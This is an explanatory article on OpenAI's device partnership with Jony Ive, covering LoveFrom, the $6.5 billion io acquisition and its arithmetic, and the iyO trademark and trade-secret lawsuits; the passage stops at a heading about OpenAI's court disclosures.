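# OpenAI's hardware partnership with Jony Ive

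## OpenAI, Jony Ive and the companies involved

OpenAI president Greg Brockman confirmed in July 2026 that the company is building "a family of devices", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is building ‘a family of devices,’ Greg Brockman confirms* (2026). Jony Ive, who led Apple's design team when it made the iPhone, is the devices' designer and now works with OpenAI from his own independent firm.

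### OpenAI before the devices

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, led by chief executive Sam Altman. It became widely known in late 2022 with ChatGPT, a chatbot that people can question in ordinary language through a website or an app. It also charges other businesses to use its models, the trained programs that produce ChatGPT's answers. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had never shipped a physical product when it bought Ive's hardware startup in 2025.

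OpenAI depends on other companies' devices. People away from a desk nearly always talk to ChatGPT on a phone, and nearly every phone runs an operating system from Apple or Google. Those two companies set the rules for their app stores, and they decide what an app may do while the screen is off and which assistant responds when the owner holds down a button. Both also have their own assistants to promote.

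In *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, a Fortune article, Forlini and Herrera (2026) describe a commercial worry for OpenAI, which no longer has an undisputed lead in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. With its own device, OpenAI could keep customers even when a rival's model is just as good, and no competitor could cut off its access to them. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fortune that OpenAI was "being forced to build hardware" to gain more control over how people use its products.

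OpenAI's own explanation is loftier than these outsiders' readings. In *A letter from Sam & Jony*, Altman and Ive (2025) wrote that computers were now "seeing, thinking and understanding" while people still reached them through "traditional products and interfaces". Both explanations could be true. The commercial motive explains why OpenAI would sell the hardware itself, but a wish for better interfaces alone doesn't, because OpenAI could license its models to a company that already makes hardware.

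### Ive at Apple

Ive is British and studied design at Newcastle Polytechnic. In 1989 he won a travel scholarship with a design for a futuristic phone, the Orator, and used it to visit San Francisco and Silicon Valley, according to a September 2024 New York Times profile reprinted in the Deccan Herald. He then worked at Tangerine, a London design firm that had Apple as a client. Apple hired him in 1992.

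*Before he revolutionized tech with Steve Jobs, Jony Ive wanted to quit* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) retells an episode from Walter Isaacson's biography of Jobs, Apple's co-founder, in which Ive nearly left the company. By 1996 Ive ran the design department, but under Gil Amelio, then chief executive, the department's job was to supply a model of a product's outside, and the engineers then made the inside work as cheaply as they could. Ive was planning to resign when Jobs came back in 1997, more than a decade after Apple had ousted him, and told employees that the mission was "not just to make money but to make great products". Ive stayed, and Jobs, who had been looking for a designer outside the company, changed his mind after touring Ive's studio.

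Ive formally reported to Apple's head of hardware, but he regularly had lunch with Jobs and visited him at home, and Jobs told Isaacson that Ive was "not just a designer". A former colleague from both Apple and LoveFrom, Ive's later firm, told Forlini and Herrera that Ive pushed the studio further than many people there thought necessary and shielded it from pressure over costs and deadlines. A designer can do that only with the chief executive's support. Ive now needs that support from Altman, who also has to attend to a planned stock market listing and competition with other AI companies.

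The products of those years included the iMac of 1998, the iPod, the iPhone, the iPad and the Apple Watch. Apple made Ive senior vice president of industrial design in 1997 and chief design officer in 2015, according to 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive Archives*. But the New York Times profile also mentions MacBooks so thin that their keyboards malfunctioned, and a $17,000 gold watch that even devoted Apple customers mocked. Critics attributed both to a taste for form over function.

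Ive may also have regrets about the iPhone. Clive Grinyer, a friend since their time at Tangerine, told Forlini and Herrera, "I think he feels some responsibility for what happened with the iPhone." Grinyer was referring to the harms that people now blame on smartphones, such as compulsive use and toxic social media. This is a friend's impression, but the 2024 profile also described the OpenAI project as a search for something less socially disruptive than the iPhone.

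Apple (2019) announced on 27 June that Ive would leave to form an independent design company, with Apple among its "primary clients". Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said that Apple and Ive would keep working together on exclusive projects. The announcement also named Evans Hankey as one of the leaders of Apple's design team. Hankey later left Apple too, and in 2024 helped Ive found the startup that OpenAI would buy. Ive's consulting agreement with Apple ended in July 2022, before he began working with OpenAI in 2023.

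### LoveFrom

Reisinger (2019) reported in *Jony Ive’s Departure Means Big Changes Are Coming to Apple* that Ive had named the new firm LoveFrom and told the Financial Times he would run it with Marc Newson, an Australian industrial designer who was also leaving Apple. Newson had joined Apple in 2014 to work on the watch. LoveFrom's name comes from a remark Jobs made to Apple's staff in 2007 that making a thing with great care and love is a way to show appreciation to humanity.

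LoveFrom had 50 to 60 employees in San Francisco in July 2026, according to Forlini and Herrera. Monocle's *Jony Ive joins OpenAI*, an interview from around the time of the 2025 deal, puts the number at 60. So the firm has not grown, while the OpenAI team that engineers the devices has passed 400 people. LoveFrom's staff include architects, typographers, writers, user-interface designers, colour specialists, sculptors who build products by hand, and someone who used to develop special effects for films.

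LoveFrom's staff do some unpaid work for causes or people they like. They also work on the firm's own projects, such as restoring old buildings in Jackson Square, on which Ive had spent nearly $90 million by 2024. Paying clients cover the firm's costs, and paid it as much as $200 million a year, according to the New York Times profile.

The firm tends to begin a project with months or years of research, which it prints and binds. Before it designed fastenings for a jacket by the Italian clothing brand Moncler, it started a five-volume history of buttons and other garment fasteners that begins in prehistory. "Five years we've been working on this, and we absolutely love it," Ive told the New York Times. The jacket, which went on sale for more than $2,000, uses magnetic buttons to attach a layer of goose down to a choice of outer shells. The designers produced four thick books for Ferrari,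 including one about speed, before they drew a car.

Accounts of daily life at the firm are warm. Forlini and Herrera describe employees who write thank-you notes and design small gifts for one another, a custom from Apple's studio. Monocle's interviewer saw an in-house medical centre called Ernie's and a staircase to the design studio that almost no outsiders are allowed to climb. Ive explained that people who handle "fragile concepts" need to work amid "trust and care". Most of this comes from Ive, his friends and colleagues, or journalists he showed round, and a disgruntled client might describe the firm differently.

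Airbnb, the home rental company, became a LoveFrom client in 2020. LoveFrom helped to redesign its review system and gave its app three-dimensional icons. It also developed an idea called "travel postcards", which Airbnb turned into a range of unusual places to stay, including a replica of the X-Men mansion. The ornate graphics surprised people who associated Ive with minimalist design. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, is a friend of Altman and later arranged for him to meet Ive.

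#### The Ferrari Luce

LoveFrom's largest finished product is the Luce, Ferrari's first fully electric car. John Elkann runs Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company and Ferrari's largest shareholder. He went to LoveFrom because he admired how the Apple Watch had turned an analogue object into a digital one, and the partnership began in 2021. Elkann recalled an hours-long meeting solely about the steering wheel's size and how a driver should hold it. Ferrari's chief test driver then tried a prototype of the wheel.

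Ferrari unveiled the Luce in May 2026, and many people hated it. It is a four-door, five-seat family car priced at €550,000, from a company famous for low petrol-powered sports cars, and people on social media compared it to a vacuum cleaner, according to Reuters' *Ferrari's divisive new EV car needs to be 'digested', company exec says* (2026). Gianmaria Fulgenzi, the executive in the headline, argued that people needed to see the car many times to take it in, and Ferrari insisted that customers were interested. By July the company admitted that it had not expected so much hostility, according to *Ferrari Says It 'Didn't Expect' The Level Of Hate* (Kalmowitz, 2026).

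Journalists who went to the launch mostly liked the car, though nobody outside Ferrari had yet driven it. Bennett (2026), one of those journalists, suggested in *I tried Ferrari's most hated car yet* that people who look at new products every day have a weakness for novelty. Bennett also noted that Ferrari's shares had lost 8 per cent of their value, about €7 billion, since the unveiling, though the design may account for only part of that fall.

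The most common complaint about the Luce was that it doesn't look like a Ferrari, which is less of a concern for OpenAI because it has no earlier devices to compare a new one with. But the episode does show that Ive's involvement doesn't protect a product from ridicule, and that reviewers' approval may be a poor guide to what the public will think. The Luce was unveiled nearly five years after the partnership began, which gives some idea of LoveFrom's pace on a big commission.

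### LoveFrom, io Products and the OpenAI hardware group

Press accounts of the OpenAI project often confuse LoveFrom with two other organisations.

io Products was a startup. Ive founded it in 2024 with Hankey, Scott Cannon and Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who had overseen the development of the iPhone, and it gathered the engineers and manufacturing experts that a design firm lacks. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it was buying the company, for a reported $6.5 billion, and completed the purchase that July. At first everyone called it simply "io". A trademark dispute put a stop to that in OpenAI's own announcements, which switched to "io Products, Inc.", a change that the technology writer Gruber (2025) took for a stopgap.

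The OpenAI hardware group is what the io team became after the purchase. Cannon, Hankey, Tan and around 50 other engineers, designers and researchers turned into OpenAI employees, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal*. A year later the group had more than 400 people. (Apple uses a similar number for something else. It claims that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI.)

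When the deal closed, Altman and Ive said that Ive and LoveFrom "remain independent" and have "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI". OpenAI owns the hardware company Ive co-founded and employs the people he recruited for it, but Ive himself still works for LoveFrom, whose clients include OpenAI.

Reporters have understandably confused the companies' roles. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "hiring the creator of the Apple iPhone" and that Ive and his team would join the company. More than a year later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, called the product "io-designed", though io had long since merged into OpenAI and LoveFrom provides the design. The mistake is small, since some of io's own staff were designers and the hardware group still works in io's old building, which backs onto LoveFrom's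 courtyard.

When Apple sued over trade secrets in July 2026, it named OpenAI, io Products, Tan and another former Apple employee, Chang Liu, as defendants, but not Ive.

### On the record, reported, alleged

OpenAI had released no device when Brockman spoke, so the public knew about its plans only from what people had said, and some of those people were more reliable sources than others.

A statement is *on the record* if a named OpenAI executive or Ive made it in public, or if OpenAI made it in a court filing. LoveFrom's independence is on the record, for example, because Altman and Ive announced it under their own names. One reason to rely on such statements is that OpenAI would find it awkward to retract them. But OpenAI chooses what to announce and how vaguely. Brockman's phrase "family of devices" is also on the record, but it doesn't specify what the devices are.

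A claim is *reported* if a news outlet or analyst published it on the word of unnamed sources and OpenAI has not confirmed it. The best-known example is Bloomberg's description of the first product as a kind of home speaker, with mechanical parts that move to imitate human behaviour. The sources may well be right, but articles that repeat the story are not further evidence for it. Constantin's headline presents the speaker as fact, for example, but the article relies on Bloomberg and so on the same anonymous sources.

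Apple alleges in a lawsuit that two former employees, now at OpenAI, unlawfully took confidential information about Apple's suppliers and unreleased products. OpenAI has replied that it knows of no evidence that the allegations have merit. As the defendant, OpenAI has as much reason to deny the allegations as Apple has to press them, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

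## How the partnership began and became a $6.5 billion purchase

Ive and Altman met in 2023. Ive credits Charlie, one of his twin sons, who was about 19 when he told his father about ChatGPT. Charlie's excitement made Ive curious enough to contact Altman, and the two men became friends. Ive told this story in a joint interview for the New York Times, which appears in The Star's *OpenAI unites with Jony Ive in US$6.5bil deal to create AI devices* (2025).

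In the newspaper's 2024 profile of Ive, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the go-between is instead Brian Chesky, the Airbnb chief executive, who arranged a dinner between Ive, his designer, and Altman, his close friend. The two accounts are compatible, since Charlie probably prompted Ive's interest before Chesky introduced the two men.

The dinner took place at Spruce, a Michelin-starred restaurant in San Francisco. Altman and Ive discussed why generative AI, which produces text and images on request, might make a new kind of computer possible. It could summarise a person's messages and put the important ones first, or identify a plant, and might eventually handle complicated requests such as booking a trip. After several more dinners they agreed to build a product, with LoveFrom leading the design.

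### The talks reach the press

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the talks between Altman and Ive on 26 September 2023, citing two people familiar with the matter. The talks were about what hardware for the AI age could look like, but it was unclear what the device would be or whether Altman and Ive would build one, according to Reuters' *Ex-Apple designer Ive, OpenAI's Altman discuss AI hardware* (2023). Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had joined some of the conversations.

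The Financial Times went further, citing three sources who described "advanced talks" on a joint venture to build the "iPhone of artificial intelligence" with more than $1 billion from SoftBank. Altman had already chosen LoveFrom to develop OpenAI's first consumer device, and he and Ive had held brainstorming sessions at Ive's studio, according to *OpenAI and Jony Ive in talks to raise $1bn from SoftBank*, Today in the Markets' repost of the newspaper's report.

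"Advanced" is hard to reconcile with SiliconANGLE's *‘AiPhone’?* (2023), a summary from the same week that describes the project as at an early stage and the device's features and target market as still unsettled. Perhaps the talks about money had progressed further than the talks about the product.

The profile a year later doesn't mention the $1 billion from SoftBank. It names the backers as Ive himself and Emerson Collective, the company of Laurene Powell Jobs, Steve Jobs's widow. The project could raise up to $1 billion from technology investors by the end of 2024, so the target was about the same but the expected source had changed. SoftBank did invest heavily in OpenAI itself, leading a $40 billion funding round in March 2025.

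### Ive confirms the project and founds io

Ive said nothing in public about the project until a year after those reports, when he confirmed it in the New York Times profile. He had shown the paper's reporter around in June 2024 and said he hadn't talked to anybody about his firm's work for five years. Marc Newson, his partner at LoveFrom, told the reporter that they were still working out what the product would be and when to release it. Morris (2024) reported the news in Fortune on 23 September, in *Sam Altman and Apple’s legendary designer Jony Ive are collaborating*, and still described the project as "undisclosed".

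The new company already had a home in the Little Fox Theater, a 32,000-square-foot building behind LoveFrom's courtyard. Ive had found it in February 2024, and it cost $60 million. He had also hired about ten people, including Tang Tan and Evans Hankey, both from Apple. The reporter saw the pair wheeling office chairs loaded with papers and cardboard boxes, which held the earliest ideas for the device, between the theater and LoveFrom's studio.

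The company began in 2024, but the exact month is harder to establish. In their letter of 21 May 2025, Altman and Ive wrote that Ive had founded io "one year ago" with Scott Cannon, Hankey and Tan, once it had become clear that their ambitions "demanded an entirely new company". Taken literally, that means May 2024, three months after Ive found the building. He may have secured the premises before setting up the company, or "one year ago" may be approximate.

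The letter also dates the start of the collaboration between LoveFrom and OpenAI to "two years ago", which fits the dinners of 2023. Ive confused the timeline a little when he told the New York Times that he had founded io with several peers, and that it was clear only by early 2025 that he and Altman wanted to form a partnership. The two had agreed on a product well before then, and OpenAI had taken a stake in io at the end of 2024, so Ive probably meant that early 2025 was when they thought of combining the companies.

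### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI announced the purchase on 21 May 2025 with the letter, a film and joint interviews. According to the letter, the companies were merging so that io's staff could work "more intimately" with OpenAI's researchers, engineers and product teams.

The company OpenAI was buying had no product on sale, so its main asset was its staff of about 55 people, five times as many as the previous summer. Cannon, Hankey and Tan were to report to Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president of product, who would oversee the io division.

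The deal gave Ive's firm LoveFrom, which OpenAI did not buy, a role at OpenAI that may extend well beyond devices. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's io with plans for AI devices*, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected LoveFrom to oversee the design of OpenAI's hardware and all its software, which would include ChatGPT. Altman and Ive were less specific in their letter and didn't mention what OpenAI would pay LoveFrom or how long the arrangement would last.

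Bloomberg's report, carried by The Japan Times, described the purchase as a way to secure Ive's services, yet Ive was the only founder of the acquired company who didn't join OpenAI. His ties to OpenAI are presumably a contract between it and his own firm, and a good deal of OpenAI stock. The New York Times called the sale a significant windfall for him, and because OpenAI paid in its own shares, the size of the windfall depends on how well OpenAI does.

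The deal needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to close it that summer, according to MacStories' *OpenAI to Buy Jony Ive’s Stealth Startup for $6.5 Billion*. Some coverage was premature. Fortune, for example, wrote on the first day that OpenAI "has acquired" io. The merger took effect seven weeks later. On 9 July 2025, OpenAI added a note to the top of the letter announcing that the team had "officially merged" with the company. By then, a trademark dispute had forced OpenAI to stop using the name io by itself.

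### How the price adds up

The letter contains no price, and OpenAI and LoveFrom declined to give the New York Times any financial details, including whether OpenAI would pay in cash or stock. CNBC described an all-equity deal and reported that, according to OpenAI, the company was paying $5 billion because it already owned 23 per cent of io (NBC DFW, *OpenAI is buying iPhone designer Jony Ive's AI devices startup*, 2025).

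The total follows from those two figures. As SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive’s io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025) sets out, the $5 billion in shares was for the 77 per cent of io that OpenAI did not yet own. The value of the whole company was therefore

$5 billion ÷ 0.77 ≈ $6.49 billion,

and OpenAI's existing 23 per cent was worth the remaining $1.49 billion.

This explains why WRVO (2025), a public radio station that ran NPR's story, reported "just under $6.5 billion" and Bloomberg "nearly" that much, while most headlines rounded it to $6.5 billion. CNBC put the same deal at about $6.4 billion, which CryptoSlate's *OpenAI ventures into hardware with $6.4B deal* splits into $5 billion of new shares and $1.4 billion for the existing stake. Those parts don't quite match the percentages, because $1.4 billion is slightly less than 22 per cent of $6.4 billion. Someone may have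 truncated $1.49 billion to $1.4 billion before adding, or the $5 billion may itself be rounded, since 77 per cent of $6.4 billion is $4.93 billion.

The $6.5 billion in the headlines is a valuation of all of io, including the stake OpenAI already owned. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay $5 billion for the rest. At the price agreed in May, its existing stake was worth $1.49 billion, but OpenAI may have paid much less for it a few months earlier.

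OpenAI's Startup Fund had separately invested in Ive's startup, io, in 2024, according to the New York Times's sources. If the fund still held those shares, it was one of the sellers. The buyer and sellers already knew each other very well, so the price is weaker evidence of io's worth than a price from an open auction would be.

### The film and what it left out

The film accompanying the letter runs about ten minutes. Altman and Ive hug and drink espresso in a café in San Francisco's North Beach, and talk about their friendship, the city and the future of computers. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and investor, wasn't sure what to call it. In *OpenAI & IO*, he described it as part background to the deal, part trailer and "generally a love letter to San Francisco". He saw a risk in adding more hype to two names that already attracted plenty.

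In the film, Altman said he wanted people to make "all sorts of wonderful things" with AI, and that the mission was to design "a family of devices" for this purpose. Brockman used the same phrase 14 months later. The film's argument for new hardware is that AI has changed what computers can do, but the laptops and phones people use it on come from an earlier time. Altman put this more bluntly to the New York Times, speaking of going beyond "legacy products".

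He and Ive told the newspaper that they hoped to share details "next year", meaning 2026, but they did not commit to a release date. They declined to say what the devices could look like or how they might work.

The film's lack of detail annoyed some of the people most eager to learn more. Ben Lovejoy, who writes for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, nominated it for "most frustrating video of the year" because it promised a completely new concept but gave so few clues to what it was. In *The io device is mysterious and important*, Lovejoy (2025) transcribed the whole film to look for hints, and thought it easier to tell what the device was not than what it was.

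Secrecy before a launch is normal for anyone trained at Apple, but it was unusual to publicize a project so much so early. Apple in Ive's time generally kept quiet until it had a product to show, whereas OpenAI was announcing a purchase and could hardly have issued billions of dollars' worth of shares in secret.

### Why Ive wanted to do it

Ive told the New York Times that he wanted to work with Altman partly because of his misgivings about the iPhone. He said he bore "a lot of the responsibility" for the effects of such devices, by which he meant the anxiety and distraction of being constantly connected. Altman compared his own experience of technology to "being jostled on a crowded street in New York" and said that AI might help people make sense of the noise.

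The 2024 profile had hinted at this regret before the announcement, and Ive's friend Clive Grinyer was still talking about it in 2026, when he told Forlini and Herrera that the iPhone "became a gateway to this terrible world".

Ive also had other motives. He said he had felt somewhat lost after leaving Apple in 2019 and was eager to find his next act, and that ChatGPT had captivated him. The talk at Spruce, as the profile recounts it, was about what AI could do for people rather than the harm from smartphones. The letter doesn't mention that harm either. It describes the ideas behind the project as "optimistic and hopeful" and says they "made everyone smile".

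Some of what Ive said that week was clearly rehearsed. The letter page quotes him as saying that everything he has learned over 30 years has led him "to this moment", and he used nearly the same sentence in interviews with Bloomberg and the New York Times. That doesn't make it insincere, but it is a reason to give more weight to what he and his friends have said at other times.

He also said that no "fiscal imperative" was driving the partnership. Readers may be somewhat skeptical, since the sale was making him a great deal of money, but he was already rich and could have retired.

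It is unclear whether another device is a good remedy for too much attention to devices. The New York Times expected the pair to aim for "ambient computing", in which a pendant or a pair of glasses constantly takes in the user's surroundings and answers questions about them. Such a device might well free people from staring at a screen, but it would be harder to put away than a phone and would bring an AI company into moments of the day that a phone in a pocket mostly doesn't capture.

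### Doubts about the price

OpenAI was buying a one-year-old, unprofitable company that had not shown a product. The company had about 55 people, so the $6.5 billion price came to nearly $120 million per person. The deal was by far OpenAI's largest acquisition, and OpenAI was also trying to buy Windsurf, an AI programming tool, for about $3 billion.

The New York Times called the purchase a steep outlay for a company with heavy costs, and cited financial documents in which OpenAI expected sales of about $3.7 billion in one year and $11.6 billion in the next. OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, was trying to become a for-profit business, and SoftBank could halve its investment if that didn't happen by the end of 2025. When the reporters asked where the money for io would come from, Altman replied, "We'll be fine. Thanks for the concern."

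He could have given a better answer by pointing out that OpenAI was paying in shares. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and $5 billion is about 1.7 per cent of that. The purchase used none of the cash that OpenAI needed for computers and salaries, and the other shareholders would break even if io added $5 billion to the company's value. If the $300 billion valuation was too high, the real price was less than $5 billion, and io's owners got the worse bargain. But every existing owner ended up with a slightly smaller stake in OpenAI, and developing and manufacturing a device would take plenty of cash later.

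A harder objection is that others had tried this and failed. Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, raised $241 million and made an AI pin that clipped to the wearer's shirt. Altman was one of its investors. The pin flopped, and the company shut down soon afterwards. Lovejoy had argued in 2024 that the AI gadgets of the time were like attempts to invent the iPod after the iPhone. People already carry a phone that can do the job. Ive's team had far more experience of mass production than Humane's did, but that experience doesn't give people a reason to buy a second device.

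OpenAI also had a cheaper way to get into hardware, which it had already begun. In November 2024 it hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the development of Meta's Orion augmented-reality glasses, to run its robotics and consumer hardware work. It could have let her recruit a team gradually. Buying io gave it an existing team, many of whom had worked together for decades, and kept Ive involved. The public terms don't show how much of the $5 billion was for the team and how much was for Ive.

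Before the deal closed, Palazzolo predicted in *The Coming Culture Clash for Jony Ive's Io and OpenAI*, an article for The Information, that the two companies would have trouble working together. Their different paces could cause friction. OpenAI can release a chatbot and correct its faults the following week, while Ive's firm had spent five years researching the history of buttons.

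## The lawsuit over the name "io"

OpenAI's first legal trouble over the purchase came from iyO (pronounced "eye-oh"), a much smaller company with almost the same name as io. It makes a voice-controlled computer that people wear in their ears. According to a press release from iyO (2026), the technology goes back to research that began in 2018 at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, and iyO became a separate company in 2021. Its main product, the iyO One, costs $999, and buyers need a custom fitting and an ear-cleaning appointment.

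iyO sued OpenAI, io Products, Altman and Ive on 9 June 2025, 19 days after they announced the purchase. It was trying to raise money at the time, and it already held a US trademark registration for "IYO". Jason Rugolo, its founder and chief executive, said he was "happy to compete on product" but was shocked that his competitors had chosen the same name. They had known about his company for years.

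### Meetings before the lawsuit

In 2022 Rugolo pitched his idea to Apollo Projects, an investment firm that Altman had started with his brothers, and to LoveFrom. Both turned him down, according to *AI device startup that sued OpenAI and Jony Ive is now suing*, an Associated Press story published by NewsNation. "I feel kind of stupid now," Rugolo said, recalling many meetings and demonstrations for at least seven people.

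That year Rugolo also tried to recruit Evans Hankey, who was still at Apple. iyO maintains that it told her about its forthcoming device. But in a declaration, a signed statement to the court quoted in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO*, Hankey said that on their call Rugolo had described audio technology for the ear with voice input, but hadn't named his company or mentioned AI.

Altman declared that he and Ive had settled on "io" in the summer of 2023, as a reference to "input/output", the movement of information into and out of a computer. They acquired the web address io.com that August. By then both men's firms had heard Rugolo's pitch, so they could already have known of iyO. But the phrase is common in computing, and Google had long called its annual developer event I/O.

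On 4 March 2025 Rugolo emailed Altman to ask for $10 million. Altman declined the same day because he was working on "something competitive", which he said was called io. Rugolo replied "ruh roh" and asked whether Altman wanted to work together. Rugolo therefore knew the name more than two months before the public did. OpenAI's lawyers suggested that he threatened to sue over it only when he saw that OpenAI wouldn't do business with him.

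Tang Tan agreed to see iyO's product that spring as a favour to a former mentor. He refused to sign a confidentiality agreement because he didn't want io to receive iyO's secrets. According to OpenAI's filing, Rugolo offered him the whole company for $200 million after the demonstration, once the others had left. Tan showed no interest. On 23 May, two days after the purchase became public, Peter Welinder emailed Altman that iyO's device was "very orthogonal to ours and doesn't really work yet", as *The Verge* reported in *Sam Altman takes his ‘io’ trademark battle public*. This would have helped OpenAI in court, but Altman had already called the project competitive in writing.

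### What iyO had to show

A trademark case can take years to reach trial, and by then a famous newcomer may have made the older name worthless. The older name's owner can ask a judge to stop the newcomer from using the name in the meantime. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts 14 days at most, while a preliminary injunction can last until the case ends.

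The test for both is nearly the same, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets it out. The owner must show that it will probably win at trial and that, without an order, it will probably suffer irreparable harm, which means harm that a later payment can't fix. The balance of hardship must also favour the owner, and the order must be in the public interest. Judges may accept a somewhat weaker case, one that raises "serious questions", if the hardship falls much more heavily on the owner.

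To win at trial, iyO would need to show that it has a valid trademark, which its registration generally establishes, and that OpenAI's use of "io" was likely to confuse consumers. Courts in California assess the likelihood of confusion using eight factors, including how similar the names are, how closely related the products are, and what the defendant intended.

iyO argued that people who come across its earpiece may think OpenAI made it, because OpenAI is so much better known. This is the reverse of the usual trademark confusion, in which shoppers mistake a newcomer's product for the established company's. Most of the argument was about confusion because, once a judge finds that the trademark owner will probably win, the law also presumes irreparable harm unless the other side rebuts it.

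### The order against the name

Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order on 20 June 2025 that stopped the defendants from using "io" to market or sell products related to iyO's. Two days later OpenAI took down its web page about the venture, including the film. Altman called the lawsuit "silly, disappointing and wrong".

OpenAI reposted the letter in July with the startup's name changed, and within days iyO asked Thompson to hold the defendants in contempt. At a September hearing, Thompson agreed that the new page's language was similar to the old one's but questioned whether it marketed any actual products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025). The next day she ruled that iyO had not shown a violation.

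The defendants had meanwhile appealed. They argued that the lawsuit was premature because io had not released or advertised a product and wouldn't do so for at least a year. On 3 December, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025). They thought iyO had a plausible claim that the film was an advertisement, because it was meant to build anticipation for the first device. They also thought that even if it wasn't, a product was coming soon enough for iyO to sue.

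The judges also upheld Thompson's finding on confusion. The names differ by one letter and sound identical, and both companies had promised a more natural way of using AI than through a traditional computer. The judges also cited io's description of its product as "competitive" with iyO's. As evidence of harm, they relied on statements from Rugolo and iyO's investors that the io announcement had endangered the startup's fundraising.

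But they read the order as covering only products similar enough to iyO's "audio computer", which left OpenAI free to use the name on unrelated ones. That left open whether the order covered a device that people talk to but don't wear.

### OpenAI drops the name

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it would not use "io" for its devices. Welinder, by then a vice president and general manager, declared that a review after the acquisition had led the defendants to decide not to use the name, in any capitalization, to name, advertise, market or sell AI hardware. OpenAI asked Thompson to leave the temporary order in place and to postpone the hearing on a longer injunction from April to January 2027.

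In March, Thompson refused OpenAI's request for a delay. She considered the company not diligent because it had waited more than six months after completing the acquisition to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026). On 23 April she granted iyO the preliminary injunction.

OpenAI had argued that the court had nothing left to forbid. Courts are wary of that argument because a defendant could stop when sued and start again after the case ends. The defendant therefore has to make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct won't recur, and Thompson found Welinder's declaration insufficient.

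One reason was a company named Weynorth Limited. iyO had found eight trademark applications from Weynorth, covering computer hardware, for names and logos very similar to those in the May 2025 announcement. When iyO asked for documents about Weynorth, the defendants objected without saying whether they were connected to it. At the hearing on 14 April, they said that Weynorth had abandoned the applications four days earlier. Thompson declined to consider this because it came too late under the court's rules. Her order doesn't establish who was behind Weynorth, but a clear answer from OpenAI would have made its promise more convincing.

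iyO had also commissioned a consumer survey, which put total confusion at 62.3 per cent and net confusion at 24 per cent. The net figure is what remains after subtracting the answers of a control group, so about 38 per cent of that group must have seemed confused too. Even so, 24 per cent is well above the 15 per cent that iyO gave as the usual threshold. OpenAI objected that the survey didn't show people its name or logo, and that more than 35 per cent of the respondents had household incomes below $50,000 and were unlikely to spend $1,000 on a new gadget. These are reasonable complaints, but OpenAI submitted no survey of its own. Thompson didn't rule on the method and counted the survey slightly in iyO's favour.

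OpenAI partly succeeded on another of the eight factors, how carefully customers choose. Thompson accepted that people who pay $999 for a device and have their ears cleaned for it may be hard to confuse, and treated that factor as neutral. Most of the other factors still favoured iyO.

The injunction has little effect on OpenAI if the company meant what it said about the name. It is also not a final verdict, since Thompson found only that iyO was likely to win. By then, iyO was accusing OpenAI of something more serious than copying a name.

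### The trade secret claims

These claims arose from OpenAI's defence. In his June 2025 declaration, Tan mentioned conversations with a "now former" iyO engineer who was looking for a job. He said the engineer was frustrated with iyO's slow pace and its habit of taking preorders for a product it couldn't yet sell. Tan concluded that iyO was offering "vaporware" and said his instinct was to avoid the company.

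iyO's investigators worked out that the engineer was Dan Sargent, who had led design and manufacturing there and had since moved to Apple. In July 2025 iyO sued Sargent in a California state court for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. Rugolo said that the real targets were the people who had "preyed on him from a position of power".

On 13 March 2026 iyO brought similar claims into the federal case, adding Tan and another OpenAI company, OpenAI OpCo, as defendants. MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026) gives iyO's version of events. Tan ordered an iyO One in May 2024, 11 days after Rugolo's TED talk about it appeared online, and invited Sargent to dinner nine days later. Sargent allegedly downloaded 33 secret files in the days before the dinner, which took place in San Francisco that June. He also exported 17 computer-aided design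 files to formats that iyO didn't use and gave them names such as "grgrgege.x_t".

According to iyO, Sargent has admitted taking prototypes to show Tan. 9to5Mac's *iyO amends lawsuit against OpenAI’s io, now alleges trade secret theft* reports that the complaint also alleges that a LoveFrom engineer was at the dinner and that Tan reviewed internal materials there as well as the samples.

If iyO's analysis of Sargent's laptop is right, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the gibberish file names. But activity on the laptop doesn't prove that Tan received the files or that anyone at io used them. The two sides also disagree about who wanted the meeting, though it may be true both that Tan sent the invitation and that Sargent wanted a job.

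Tan's refusal to sign a confidentiality agreement in 2025 could matter, because a company will struggle to claim trade secret protection for what it shows a competitor without one. But that wouldn't excuse the alleged transfer of files a year earlier.

iyO's estimate of the benefit to io seems inflated. It alleges that the stolen information sped up io's product development "by nearly a decade", yet its own research had begun only six years before the dinner. The estimate matters because iyO wants damages and any part of the $6.5 billion acquisition value that came from its secrets or its name.

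The defendants asked Thompson to strike the amended complaint or else dismiss it, and she scheduled a hearing for 28 July 2026. iyO had announced in May that Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits, was backing its case. The two sides had until 4 December to finish gathering evidence, and the next case conference is due on 17 December, so a trial is still some way off. Tan is also a defendant in Apple's separate trade secret suit, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026).

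### What OpenAI told the court about the device

OpenAI revealed more about the hardware in the lawsuit than it had in the film, because it had to say something about the product to show that it wouldn't compete with an earpiece.

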